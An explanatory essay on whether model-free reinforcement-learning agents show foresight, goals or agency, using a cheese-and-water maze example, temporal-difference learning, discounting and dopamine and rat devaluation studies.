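# Foresight, goals and agency in reinforcement-learning agents without an explicit model of the future

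## The question and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. Researchers use the same mathematics to study animals. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes work from the mid-1990s showing that one of the field's learning algorithms closely matches the firing of dopamine neurons in the mammalian brain.

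The simplest agents of this kind store one number for each action they can take in each situation. With enough experience, such an agent will pass up a small immediate reward and collect a larger one several steps later. Yet nothing in the agent depicts the larger reward, the steps in between, or the fact that they lie in the future. We would ordinarily credit a person who did the same with foresight, meaning that they chose an act in light of what it would lead to. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the agent deserves any of that credit and which inner states would justify it.

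The field's technical terms are also everyday words, which causes part of the trouble. The organisers of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held in May 2026, listed the interpretation of "reward" among the field's underexamined foundational commitments. "Goal", "value" and "planning" cause similar difficulties, so it helps to begin with what the terms mean within the theory.

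### Reward, return and value

In a small example maze, an agent at a fork, S, can go left into passage L, which leads to a room with cheese, or right into passage R, which leads to a room with water. Entering the cheese room gives a reward of 10, and entering the water room gives a reward of 8. Every other step gives 0, and the run ends when the agent enters either room.

A state is the agent's situation, as far as the agent can register it. In this maze, it is the agent's location. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. In this maze they are all 0 or 1. For example, going left at the fork always leads to L. The standard theory assumes that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. A decision problem with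 this property is called a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It can specify a single action, such as "always go left at S", or give each action a probability.

The reward is only the number 10, which the cheese triggers. An agent can receive that number without having any state that represents cheese.

What the agent's training aims to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with each one reduced according to its delay:

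Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts about 39% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 10. At the fork, going left brings 0 and then 10, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right brings 0 and then 8, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

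A value function is a learned estimate of expected return. V(s) is the estimate for a state, and Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking a particular action in that state. Value and reward can differ greatly. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans is almost certainly not rewarding in itself, but it has a high expected value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee. Going left at the fork likewise has a high value because of the reward it leads to, not because it is rewarding in itself.

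Values also depend on the policy, since the reward an agent can expect depends on what it will do next. If the agent chooses by coin toss at the fork, V(S) is 8.1, halfway between 9 and 7.2. If it always takes the better passage, V(S) is 9.

The difference between V and Q matters a good deal for the question of foresight. Suppose an agent has learned only that V(L) is 10 and V(R) is 8. The agent cannot use these values to choose at the fork unless it also has the information that going left leads to L. Q-values belong to the actions themselves, so an agent that stores Q(S, left) = 9 and Q(S, right) = 7.2 can pick the action with the larger value without information about where either action leads.

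The equation that ties these numbers together carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, who popularised it in the 1950s. It starts from a simple fact about returns: the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking averages over what might happen gives the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state is the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of the state expected to come after it. In symbols:

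V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The term π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability to the next state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the expected reward on the way there. For an agent that always takes the best action available, the matching equation for Q is:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

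We can solve the equation for the maze by working backwards from the end. Nothing follows the cheese room, so its value is 0. Going forward from L therefore has a value of 10, and going left at S has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Transition probabilities appear on the right-hand side of both equations, but an agent can have correct values without storing the probabilities or the equations. The equations state a condition that correct values meet, and the agent only needs numbers that meet it. A model-free agent learns these numbers by adjusting them slightly after each step, towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached.

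Suppose someone drops a crumb worth 1 just inside passage R. Going right then brings a reward of 1 immediately and 8 one step later, for a return of 1 + 7.2 = 8.2. Going left still brings no immediate reward, but its return is 9. A trained agent therefore leaves the crumb and goes left. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a case of the same form, in which learning passes credit for a high reward back to the action that led towards it, until the agent prefers that action to one with a greater immediate reward.

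How patient the agent appears depends on γ. Left is worth 10γ and right is worth 1 + 8γ, so the agent leaves the crumb only if γ is above 0.5. But γ is applied during learning. At the fork, a trained agent only compares the two learned values, which are 9 and 8.2 when γ is 0.9.

### Looking up a value and working one out

Without the crumb, the whole maze fits into four rows.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward on this step | Value of the action |
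|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | left | L | 0 | 9 |
| S | right | R | 0 | 7.2 |
| L | forward | cheese room | 10 | 10 |
| R | forward | water room | 8 | 8 |

The simplest model-free agent stores a value for each action in each state. It doesn't store the next state or the reward on each step. At the fork, it looks up the values of the two actions, 9 and 7.2, and goes left because that action has the higher value.

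A model-based agent keeps the first four columns and works out the fifth when it needs it. Its world model is the information in those columns that predicts the next state from the present state and action. At the fork, the agent uses this model to simulate going left and then forward, which yields rewards of 0 and then 10, and going right and then forward, which yields 0 and then 8. It discounts and adds the rewards, gets 9 for left and 7.2 for right, and goes left. This procedure is called forward search. Butlin's example is the R-Max algorithm, which keeps one table that predicts the state after each action and another that predicts the reward in each state. It calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the best sequence.

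Forward search does not by itself make an agent farsighted. An agent that searched only one step ahead would find a reward of 0 in both passages and have no reason to prefer either, while the model-free agent, which does not look ahead at all, would go left. Search also takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten actions to compare. Many systems therefore combine the two methods, searching a few steps ahead and using stored values for what comes after.

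Butlin describes the contrast in terms of direction. Some learning algorithms carry information about reward backwards through sequences of actions, while some methods of choosing use a learned model to look forward through them. Psychologists make a roughly similar distinction between habit and goal-directed control. Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that, in habit, the system learns which actions tend to have valuable results without explicitly representing those results. In goal-directed control, the system separately represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions bring it about, then combines the two.

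Both agents go left every time, so an observer cannot tell them apart just by watching them in the maze. An experimenter has to change something, for instance by making the cheese worthless, and then check whether the agent turns right before it has travelled the whole left-hand route again.

An agent is "model-free" if engineers built it without a separate component that predicts next states. In large problems, a neural network usually replaces the table of values. Butlin's main example is DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari video games by learning to estimate, from the pixels on the screen, the value of each possible move of the controls. Its designers gave it no model of the games. The label leaves open whether training still put some information about next states into the network, and whether such information can be recovered even from a plain table of values.

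### Four claims about the agent that goes left

"The agent goes left because it wants the cheese" is a natural thing to say about either agent. The sentence runs together at least four claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next:

1. Behaviour: the agent acts as if it maximised discounted return.
2. Training: it acts this way because a learning process favoured actions that raised its return.
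3. Representation: something inside the agent stands for what will follow from the action.
4. Purpose: the agent takes the action for the sake of what will follow.

The behaviour can exist without the training. Butlin considers a system that copies a reinforcement learner through supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each input. With enough examples of the form "at S, go left", the system will go left as reliably as the original, but its learning was never sensitive to where going left leads. It is more familiar for an agent to have the relevant history and still do badly, either because it is only halfway through training or because its maze has since been rebuilt with the cheese on the right.

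For a well-trained model-free agent in an unchanged maze, the claims about behaviour and training are not in doubt. The claim about representation is harder to settle. The stored 9 is accurate or inaccurate depending on the rewards that follow, which gives some reason to say that it is about the future. But it would be equally accurate if going left led straight to a prize worth 9, so it does not single out the cheese, the passage or the delay. It is reasonable to conclude that the agent represents how much reward to expect, and to leave open whether it represents anything that will happen.

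An agent could also represent the cheese without acting for the sake of it. It might use an accurate map of the maze to report where it will be next, but choose every turn from a table of stored values, so that the map has no influence on which way it goes. Purpose requires the consequences to bear on the choice in the right way, and it is hard to say what that way is. If it is enough that the agent came to favour going left because reward followed when it did so, then a model-free agent may act for the sake of something it does not represent. If the consequences have to be represented in the agent's state as it chooses, then it probably cannot, and whether it acts for a purpose depends on whether it represents them.

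Existing positions differ on whether agency and goals require a model of the future. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that agency itself requires one, because the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. Comparing 9 with 7.2 involves no such model. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and he looks to forward search with a model only for something like action for reasons. Dung thinks forward search is not enough even for that, because it does not by itself give a system beliefs of its own or the ability to reflect on its reasons. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, treats agency as a matter of degree, with systems becoming more agentive as they get better mechanisms for representing goals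 and calculating how to achieve them, and as their behaviour becomes more unified. Some accounts find aims in learned values without any search. Butlin's 2022 paper argues that model-free learners have goals because their learning is sensitive to what an action makes possible later, and some writers go further and ascribe intent to them. Haas proposes that to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, below the level of the whole person, a condition that does not mention search either. Those who follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett judge by behaviour, so that a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what it does. By that standard, both agents at the fork have the same goal as long as the same ascription works equally well for both. Dung accepts this as a minimal sense of having a goal, but reserves a more demanding sense for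 systems whose choices respond directly to the value of possible outcomes.

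## How a value function is learned and what it keeps of the future

A model-free agent has to learn the values in its table, such as the 9 and 7.2 at the fork. It starts with arbitrary numbers, usually zeros, and corrects them as it moves. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate by comparing it with the agent's own estimate one step later.

Haas explains temporal-difference learning with a weather forecast, an example borrowed from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday at 60%. In temporal-difference learning, the forecaster lowers Monday's figure straight away instead of waiting until Saturday to correct it against the actual weather. Tuesday's forecast is probably the better of the two because it rests on one more day of evidence.

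### One step of learning

Suppose the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It now has two estimates of the same return. One is the old value, V(s). The other is r + γV(s′), in which a reward actually received replaces part of the guess. The gap between them is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves the old value part of the way towards the new estimate:

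V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves toward its target. At 0.5, it moves halfway. The rule for action values has the same form but uses the highest action value in the next state in place of V(s′).

In the fork example, suppose every value starts at 0, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the agent goes left on every run. On the first run, stepping into passage L brings no reward and L has no value yet, so the error is 0 and the value of going left stays at 0. The next step brings the cheese, so the error is 10 and the value of going forward from L rises to 5. On the second run, L is worth 5, so the new estimate for going left is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value of going left rises halfway there, to 2.25.

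| Run | New estimate for left at S | Value of left after the update | Value of forward at L after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 7.88 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

After ten runs the value of going left is about 8.9, and it keeps closing in on 9.

The cheese affects the value at the fork only indirectly. On the fourth run, the agent updates that value before it reaches the cheese, so the fourth piece contributes nothing to the 6.19. In a longer corridor, the reward's effect would move back one state per run. The agent needs very little memory for each update. It keeps the state it left, the action, the reward and the next state only until the update is done. The update uses the fact that going left leads to L, but the table keeps only the resulting change in one number.

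An agent could instead wait until the end of each run and move the value halfway towards the whole return. This would be quicker at the fork, where the value would reach 8.44 after four runs. But the agent would have to remember its route until the run ended, and some tasks never end. Learning from one's own later estimates, which researchers call bootstrapping, avoids both problems but lets mistakes spread. If the agent wrongly valued L at 20, the value of going left would start climbing towards 18 and would come down only after finding the cheese had corrected the value of L.

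### A record or a prediction

The learned value is computed entirely from past experience. After four runs, the value at L is half of the latest reward, plus a quarter of the one before, an eighth of the one before that, and a sixteenth of the first. This is a running average that gives recent rewards more weight. The value at the fork is a more complicated sum of the same rewards. We could therefore read it as a record that going left has led to high rewards, in which case the agent seems to look ahead but is only repeating what was rewarded before.

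Textbooks treat the number as a prediction of the return to come, but it can also be read as a record of past rewards. If someone removes the cheese overnight, the 9 is still correct as a record, because the agent did receive those rewards, but it is now false as a prediction, even though nothing in the agent has changed.

Bootstrapping gives some support to the prediction reading. Suppose a trainer repeatedly starts the agent in L until going forward from there has a value of 10. The trainer then puts the agent at the fork for the first time, lets it step left, and removes it from the maze before it reaches the cheese. The update raises the value of going left from 0 to 4.5. No reward has ever followed a left turn at the fork, so 4.5 can hardly be a record of what followed one, and it makes better sense as an estimate of what would have followed. The number does come entirely from rewards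 received in L, as a defender of the record reading could point out, but a prediction can be based entirely on past data, as a weather forecast is.

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, make a similar distinction between where a prediction comes from and what it is about. They study general value functions, which estimate the discounted sum of any signal the agent receives, whether reward or something else, such as the angle of a joint. The signal, the discounting and the policy determine what is predicted. The learning rate and similar settings affect only how the agent arrives at the prediction, and so "do not change what the value function is about" (Kearney, 2020, *What's a Good Prediction?*).

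Whether a good prediction amounts to knowledge is a separate question, and some researchers make strong assumptions about it. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada equates acting knowingly with acting on an accurate value function, while arguing that such agents are not morally responsible for what they do. By that standard, a fully trained agent at the fork goes left knowingly. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) goes further and proposes that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensation and action. On this view, knowing that my keys are in my pocket means predicting that I will feel them if I put my hand there.

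Kearney and Pilarski think that researchers in this programme have not yet said what would make a prediction knowledge. They start from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, set belief aside, and ask what would make a prediction true and what would justify it. A prediction is true to the extent that it matches the return that later arrives. They give two reasons why reliable accuracy is not enough to justify a prediction.

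Accuracy depends on the states over which it is measured, and even a random guess can be perfect on a single step. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a driver who looks at the one real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts and correctly believes it is a barn. The driver is reliable at identifying barns in most places, but not in that district. Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world makes one set of cases the right one to count. The value of 9 at the fork is likewise perfectly reliable over the days when there is cheese in the room.

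Their other reason comes from an experiment in which they used recordings from a robotic arm under human control to train two general value functions to predict the elbow motor's angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The functions had the same prediction target and learning settings, and differed only in how they turned observations into a state. The first function's prediction rose and fell before the angle did, while the second's only followed the angle as it moved. Yet the second had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. If accuracy were all that justified a prediction, the second would be the better candidate for knowledge, even though it did not anticipate the movement.

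This is one signal from one dataset, and the current reading of a slow-moving joint predicts its near future fairly well, which probably lowered the follower's error. Still, the case shows that a low error does not prove anticipation. Better evidence is a prediction that changes before the event. The value at the fork does this, since it is high while the reward is still zero and the cheese is two steps away. Whether that also gives the value meaning is disputed even among people sympathetic to the programme. Kearney and Oxton (2019) argue in *Making Meaning* that such predictions lack the generality that meaning requires, and suggest that agents might supply it by using predictions to build models of their environment.

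### What one number loses, and how several restore the timing

If the 9 is a prediction, it is a very uninformative one. It does not identify the cheese or the delay, because an immediate reward of 9 would give the same number, as would an even chance of 18 or nothing. During learning, the agent also could not tell from the value alone whether it has met a large reward a few times or a small one often. After three runs, for example, the value of going left is 4.5, which is also the final value of a reward of 5 that comes one step later.

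The timing can be recovered if the agent also learns values with a second discount factor, such as γ = 0.5. The reward of 10 after one step's delay is then worth 5, while the immediate reward of 9 is still worth 9. If reward can come only immediately or one step later, an action's values under the two discount factors are enough to work out how much comes at each time. With x as the immediate reward and y as the later one, going left at the fork gives x + 0.9y = 9 and x + 0.5y = 5, so y = 10 and x = 0.

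The same works for longer delays. For a fixed policy, the value of a state under discount factor γ is a power series in γ:

V_γ(s) = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

A state's value is a power series in the discount factor γ, E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …, where E[R₁] is the expected reward on the next step, E[R₂] the expected reward on the step after, and so on. Two power series that agree over a whole range of γ must have the same coefficients, so the values across that range determine the expected reward at every delay. An agent could learn each of these values with the ordinary temporal-difference rule, without storing which states follow which.

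In practice an agent has only a few discount factors and imprecise values, and long delays are hard to tell apart. With γ at 0.5, a reward of 10 is worth 0.0098 after a delay of ten steps and 0.0049 after eleven, so a tiny learning error would hide the difference. The values must also be for the same behaviour. With the crumb in passage R, a learner with γ at 0.4 would prefer to go right and one with γ at 0.9 left. If each followed its own preference, their values would describe different futures.

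Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested how well a reward's timing can be estimated from values learned with a few discount factors. Their simulated agent moved along a track of 15 states with one reward, whose size and position changed between episodes. It learned the value of the starting cue with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small network then had to estimate from these three values when the reward would come, whatever its size. It was more accurate than networks given values learned with only one or two discount factors. It could also estimate the timing before the values were fully learned, because a value's size depends on how often the agent has met the reward, whereas the pattern across discount factors depends mainly on how far away the reward is.

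The series still loses some information. It gives only the average reward at each delay, so a certain reward of 5 on a given step looks the same as an even chance of 10 or nothing. It also doesn't distinguish cheese from water. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that animals learn a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and weight these values by current need, which would restore some information about which reward is coming. A successor representation, which stores how often the agent will visit each state, keeps even more information.

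### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

Two studies published together in *Nature* in June 2025 looked for this arrangement in the brain's dopamine neurons, whose firing resembles the prediction error δ. If each neuron's error signal had its own γ, the neurons as a group would carry information about when reward will come.

Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four odours with water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They identified 78 dopamine neurons and analysed 50 of them. On average the neurons responded less to odours that predicted later water, but the decline varied widely. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell off gradually. The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and exponential discounting fitted single neurons better than hyperbolic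 discounting did. The researchers estimated the discount factors from half of the trials, then used the neurons' responses in the other half to work out roughly when the water was due. Their method was more accurate than one that assumed a single discount factor at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds.

The same team recorded 90 neurons in 13 mice as a virtual corridor moved past the animals towards a reward. Some neurons fired more and more as the reward approached, while others fired less and less. Differences in discount factor could explain much of this variety. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task correlated at 0.45, which suggests that the discount rate is partly a property of the cell.

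The companion study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), analysed 43 dopamine neurons from six mice. It also forms a chapter of Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Four odours signalled the same amount of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds, and a fifth signalled a variable amount after 3 seconds. The neurons again differed in their discount rates, and also in their sensitivity to outcomes that were better or worse than expected. The team could reconstruct how likely different amounts of water were at different times from 450 milliseconds of neural activity after an odour. The sample is small and uneven, since two mice supplied 29 of the 43 neurons, according to the paper's supplement.

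The mice had learned something about the delays, because in both studies they began licking later when the water was due later. It is less clear that they used the information in these neurons. Masset and colleagues measured how steeply the animals' anticipatory licking declined with delay and found no correlation with the neurons' discount rates. Sousa and colleagues, however, found that on trials when the mice started licking earlier, the reward time decoded from the neurons was also earlier. But this correlation could arise if both the licking and the neurons depended on some other timing signal. Sousa and colleagues accept that the behavioural measures do not confirm that the animals use the full distribution, and they leave open how and where the brain would read it out.

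Simulations have so far shown the benefits of using it. In Sousa's foraging model, an agent with access to the whole map changes its choice of food patch as soon as dawn shortens the time left to feed, whereas an agent with ordinary values must learn new ones from experience. Sousa calls what the agent learns a kind of model, although the learning itself is model-free.

Not everyone accepts temporal-difference learning as an account of dopamine. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* proposes instead that the gradual rises in dopamine before a reward depend on the length of the pause between trials, and reports supporting experiments in mice. In favor of the temporal-difference account, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that when the experimenters stimulated cells that feed into the dopamine system, the dopamine response closely matched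 the prediction error without its reward term, which is the current value times γ (with γ below 1) minus the value a moment earlier. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, the regions where dopamine signals discount future rewards most steeply are also those where the signals average past rewards over the shortest period. One might expect this link if a single number both summarizes the past and forecasts the future.

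### What the discount factor means

So far γ has been a setting that someone chose. It can be understood as impatience, where the agent cares less about a reward the later it comes, or as risk. Suppose that after every step there is a 10% chance that the run ends. An agent at the fork that doesn't mind waiting then has a 90% chance of reaching the reward of 10, so going left is worth 9. The arithmetic is the same for an impatient agent with γ = 0.9. Sousa gives the example of a squirrel that buries an acorn, which it may forget, lose to a competitor, or find spoiled by fungus. If the danger is constant, the acorn's value should fall by the same proportion in each unit of time.

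What the 9 predicts depends on whether γ stands for risk or impatience, and we can't tell which from the table. If γ stands for risk, the agent's values include a crude assumption about the world that can be wrong. In a maze where runs never end early, for example, 9 would underestimate the expected reward. If γ stands for impatience, 9 correctly measures how much a later 10 matters to the agent.

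People and animals usually discount a reward steeply over short delays and more gradually over longer ones, rather than by a constant proportion at each step. This pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, can reverse a preference. If a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay, a reward of 8 now is worth more than a reward of 10 a step later (8 against 5). If both rewards are ten steps further off, the reward of 10 is worth more (0.83 against 0.73). Many exponential discounters together can produce this pattern, because averaging γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + t). Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built an agent from many small learners, each with its own discount factor, and the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically. The varied neurons in the *Nature* studies would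 fit such an arrangement, although neither study showed that the animals' choices come from it.

Discounting also has a purely practical use, because without it the sum of rewards in an unending task can be infinite. Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting has a serious fault when combined with function approximation. In the standard theory, one policy is better than another if its discounted value is at least as high in every state and higher in some. If each of two policies has a higher value in some states, this definition does not rank them. This does no harm when values are stored in a table, because some policy is always best in every state at once. Large problems, however, call for function approximation, such as a neural network that cannot represent every possible policy. The network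 may be unable to represent the policy that is best everywhere, and there may be no best policy among those it can represent.

For example, suppose an agent moves back and forth forever between rooms X and Y, and its network cannot tell them apart, so it must follow the same rule in both. Pressing a lever gives a reward of 10 in X and nothing in Y. Pulling it gives 12 in Y and nothing in X. With γ at 0.5, always pressing has a value of 13.3 from X and 6.7 from Y, while always pulling has a value of 8 from X and 16 from Y. Pressing is therefore better starting from X, and pulling is better starting from Y. Mixing the two gives values in between, so no available policy is best from both rooms. Over a long life, however, always pulling is better, averaging a reward of 6 per step rather than 5.

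Naik and colleagues consider several repairs. One is to rank policies by their value from the starting state, but an agent with an unending task may never see that state again. Another is to weight each state by how much time the agent spends there, but this gives the same ranking as average reward per step, whatever the discount factor, so discounting no longer affects the goal. A third is to raise γ. In the two rooms, pulling is better from both once γ exceeds 0.83. Every environment has such a threshold, but it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know beforehand, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward instead. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that a high discount factor tends to work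 when the best action is much better than the next best, but that this gap can disappear over long horizons.

The objection holds, but only in a limited set of cases. The agent at the fork can be described as maximising discounted return, because its runs end and a table can hold every policy. If an agent's life has a constant chance of ending, discounting describes the task as well as keeping sums finite. Outside such cases, it is a mistake to say that a large network in an unending task maximises discounted return unless we also specify which states count and by how much. Without that specification, we can say only that the network follows a procedure that prefers, in each state, the action with the higher estimated value.

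### Keeping up with the present or thinking about time

Even a value that predicts future reward accurately might not involve any thought about the future. *Thinking in and about time* (2019), by the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack, distinguishes a temporal updating system from a temporal reasoning system. The updating system keeps a model of how things are now. New information changes the model, and the earlier version is lost. A creature with only this system is always guided by an up-to-date picture, but it cannot represent that things used to be different or will be different later. The reasoning system represents events as happening at different times and in a certain order, and can work out what follows from that order. Hoerl and McCormack argue that adult humans have both systems and that animals and infants have only the updating system.

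The difference shows when news arrives out of order. Someone who hears that the keys were on the shelf on Tuesday, and then hears that they were in the drawer on Monday, will still look on the shelf. A creature that only updates would look in the drawer, because that is the last thing it heard.

Much animal behaviour that looks like thinking about time has a simpler explanation on this account. Scrub jays look for worms they buried a few hours ago, but prefer nuts if several days have passed and the worms will have rotted. A jay could do this without thinking of the day it buried the worms, if some internal process that runs with time changed its current estimate of what is worth digging up. Apes and ravens may keep a tool for later because the tool has acquired value. Johan Lind showed in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) that a simulated learner reproduces the main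 results of the ape and raven experiments. Much like the agent at the fork, this learner passes value back from rewards to the things that precede them.

Critics reply that Hoerl and McCormack deny animals too much. In *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time* (2019), Gerardo Viera and Eric Margolis point to evidence that animals perceive the order of events across different senses, such as a light and a sound, which suggests that they represent at least some relations in time. A system that only updates should not be able to perceive that a light came before a sound, though this is much less demanding than reasoning about next week. In *Temporal representation and reasoning in non-human animals* (2019), Angelica Kaufmann and Arnon Cahen appeal to wild male orangutans, whose long calls in the evening indicate the direction in which they will travel the next day. These calls concern a more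 distant future, but they would show reasoning about time only if the orangutan represents the journey as happening tomorrow, and does not simply call in the direction in which it is already inclined to go.

A single value function is an updating system, because each new estimate overwrites the last and the table doesn't record when anything happened. It also handles experiences badly when they are processed out of order. Suppose the value of going forward from L starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent finds cheese on Monday and an empty room on Tuesday. Learning from the two days in order gives a value of 2.5, but learning from Tuesday first gives 5. The agent gives more weight to the experience it processed last, even if that experience happened first. In one respect a value function represents even less than the system that Hoerl and McCormack describe, since it assigns a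 value to the present situation without representing the situation itself. This is compatible with the prediction reading, because later events can make the 9 true or false even though the agent treats it as a fact about going left now.

Values learned with several discount factors are a harder case, because they distinguish reward in one second from reward in six. But the delays are all measured from the present, and learning overwrites the set of values just as it overwrites a single value. An animal could use these values to start licking at the right time, much as a cook responds to a kitchen timer. To reason about time in Hoerl and McCormack's sense, the agent would also have to represent particular events in an order and draw conclusions from that order, and the learning rule gives it no way to do either.

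## What agents do when an outcome changes

An observer can tell the two agents at the fork apart only when something changes, and psychologists have used the same idea to study rats since about 1980. In a revaluation test, an experimenter changes an outcome's value, or the route to it, and then checks whether the subject changes its choice before travelling the whole route again.

### What a rat has to know and want

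The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call an animal's action goal-directed if the animal acts because it knows what the action causes and currently wants that result. A rat's lever press is goal-directed if the rat presses because it knows that pressing brings sugar and it wants sugar now. If the sight of the lever triggers the press, the rat is acting from habit, even if sugar arrives every time and the rat enjoys it.

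Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes a test of the knowledge condition called contingency degradation. Suppose a rat gets a pellet for one press in ten, and the experimenter then starts delivering pellets just as often when the rat leaves the lever alone. Pressing no longer makes any difference, so a rat that is sensitive to what its presses cause should press less. But this test doesn't separate a planner from a model-free learner very well. The rat experiences the new arrangement with the lever in front of it, so a model-free learner could also stop pressing, because the stored value of doing something else has gone up.

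Outcome devaluation is a sharper test, because the experimenter changes how much the animal wants the outcome while the lever is out of reach. Adams and Dickinson were the first to report the effect using illness, in 1981, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some of the rats later ate the pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When all the rats returned to the lever, which no longer produced pellets, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

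The lever produced nothing during the test, so no rat ever got a bad pellet for pressing. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned from scratch that pressing led to something nasty. Instead, the drop in pressing must have come from combining two things they had learned at different times: pressing brings pellets, and the pellets are now bad.

Long training can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto) gives the usual explanation, that control shifts from a goal-directed system to a habit system, and cites similar findings in humans. However, López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a contrary result by Colwill and Triola (2002), so the amount of training alone does not determine which system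 is in control.

### The fork after the cheese goes bad

We can give the agents at the fork the same test. Suppose the experimenter feeds an agent spoiled cheese in its cage, and from then on cheese brings a reward of 0 instead of 10. The agent has not returned to the maze since.

The model-based agent changes one entry in its model, the reward for entering the cheese room. At the fork, its search now gives 0 for left and 7.2 for right, and it turns right at once. This assumes that the model records what is in the room. If the model only linked the number 10 to a location, a bad experience with cheese in the cage would not change that number.

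The model-free agent's table has no entry for cheese, so the meal in the cage does not change the table's values. The value of going left is still 9, so the agent goes left. With a learning rate of 0.5, it makes two more trips before it stops going left.

| Visit to the fork | Value of left at the choice | Choice | Value of left afterwards | Value of forward at L afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
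| 1 | 9 | left | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | left | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | right | 6.75 | 2.5 |

On the first trip, the update at the fork comes before the agent finds the worthless cheese, so the new estimate is still 9. On the second trip, L has dropped to 5, so the new estimate is 4.5. The value of going left falls to 6.75, below the 7.2 for going right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would make nine trips to the left before turning right.

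The rats with 100 rewarded presses resemble the model-based agent and the rats with 500 resemble the model-free one, but rats do not always behave like either. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, to get a sucrose solution. Half the rats were injected with lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after their only session with sucrose. The other half were injected six hours later, a delay after which the illness no longer devalues the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose on offer, the rats injected immediately performed the later action less than the others did, but the earlier action just as much. An agent that only stored values would have kept up both actions, and an agent that searched ahead with an up-to-date model would have cut back on both.

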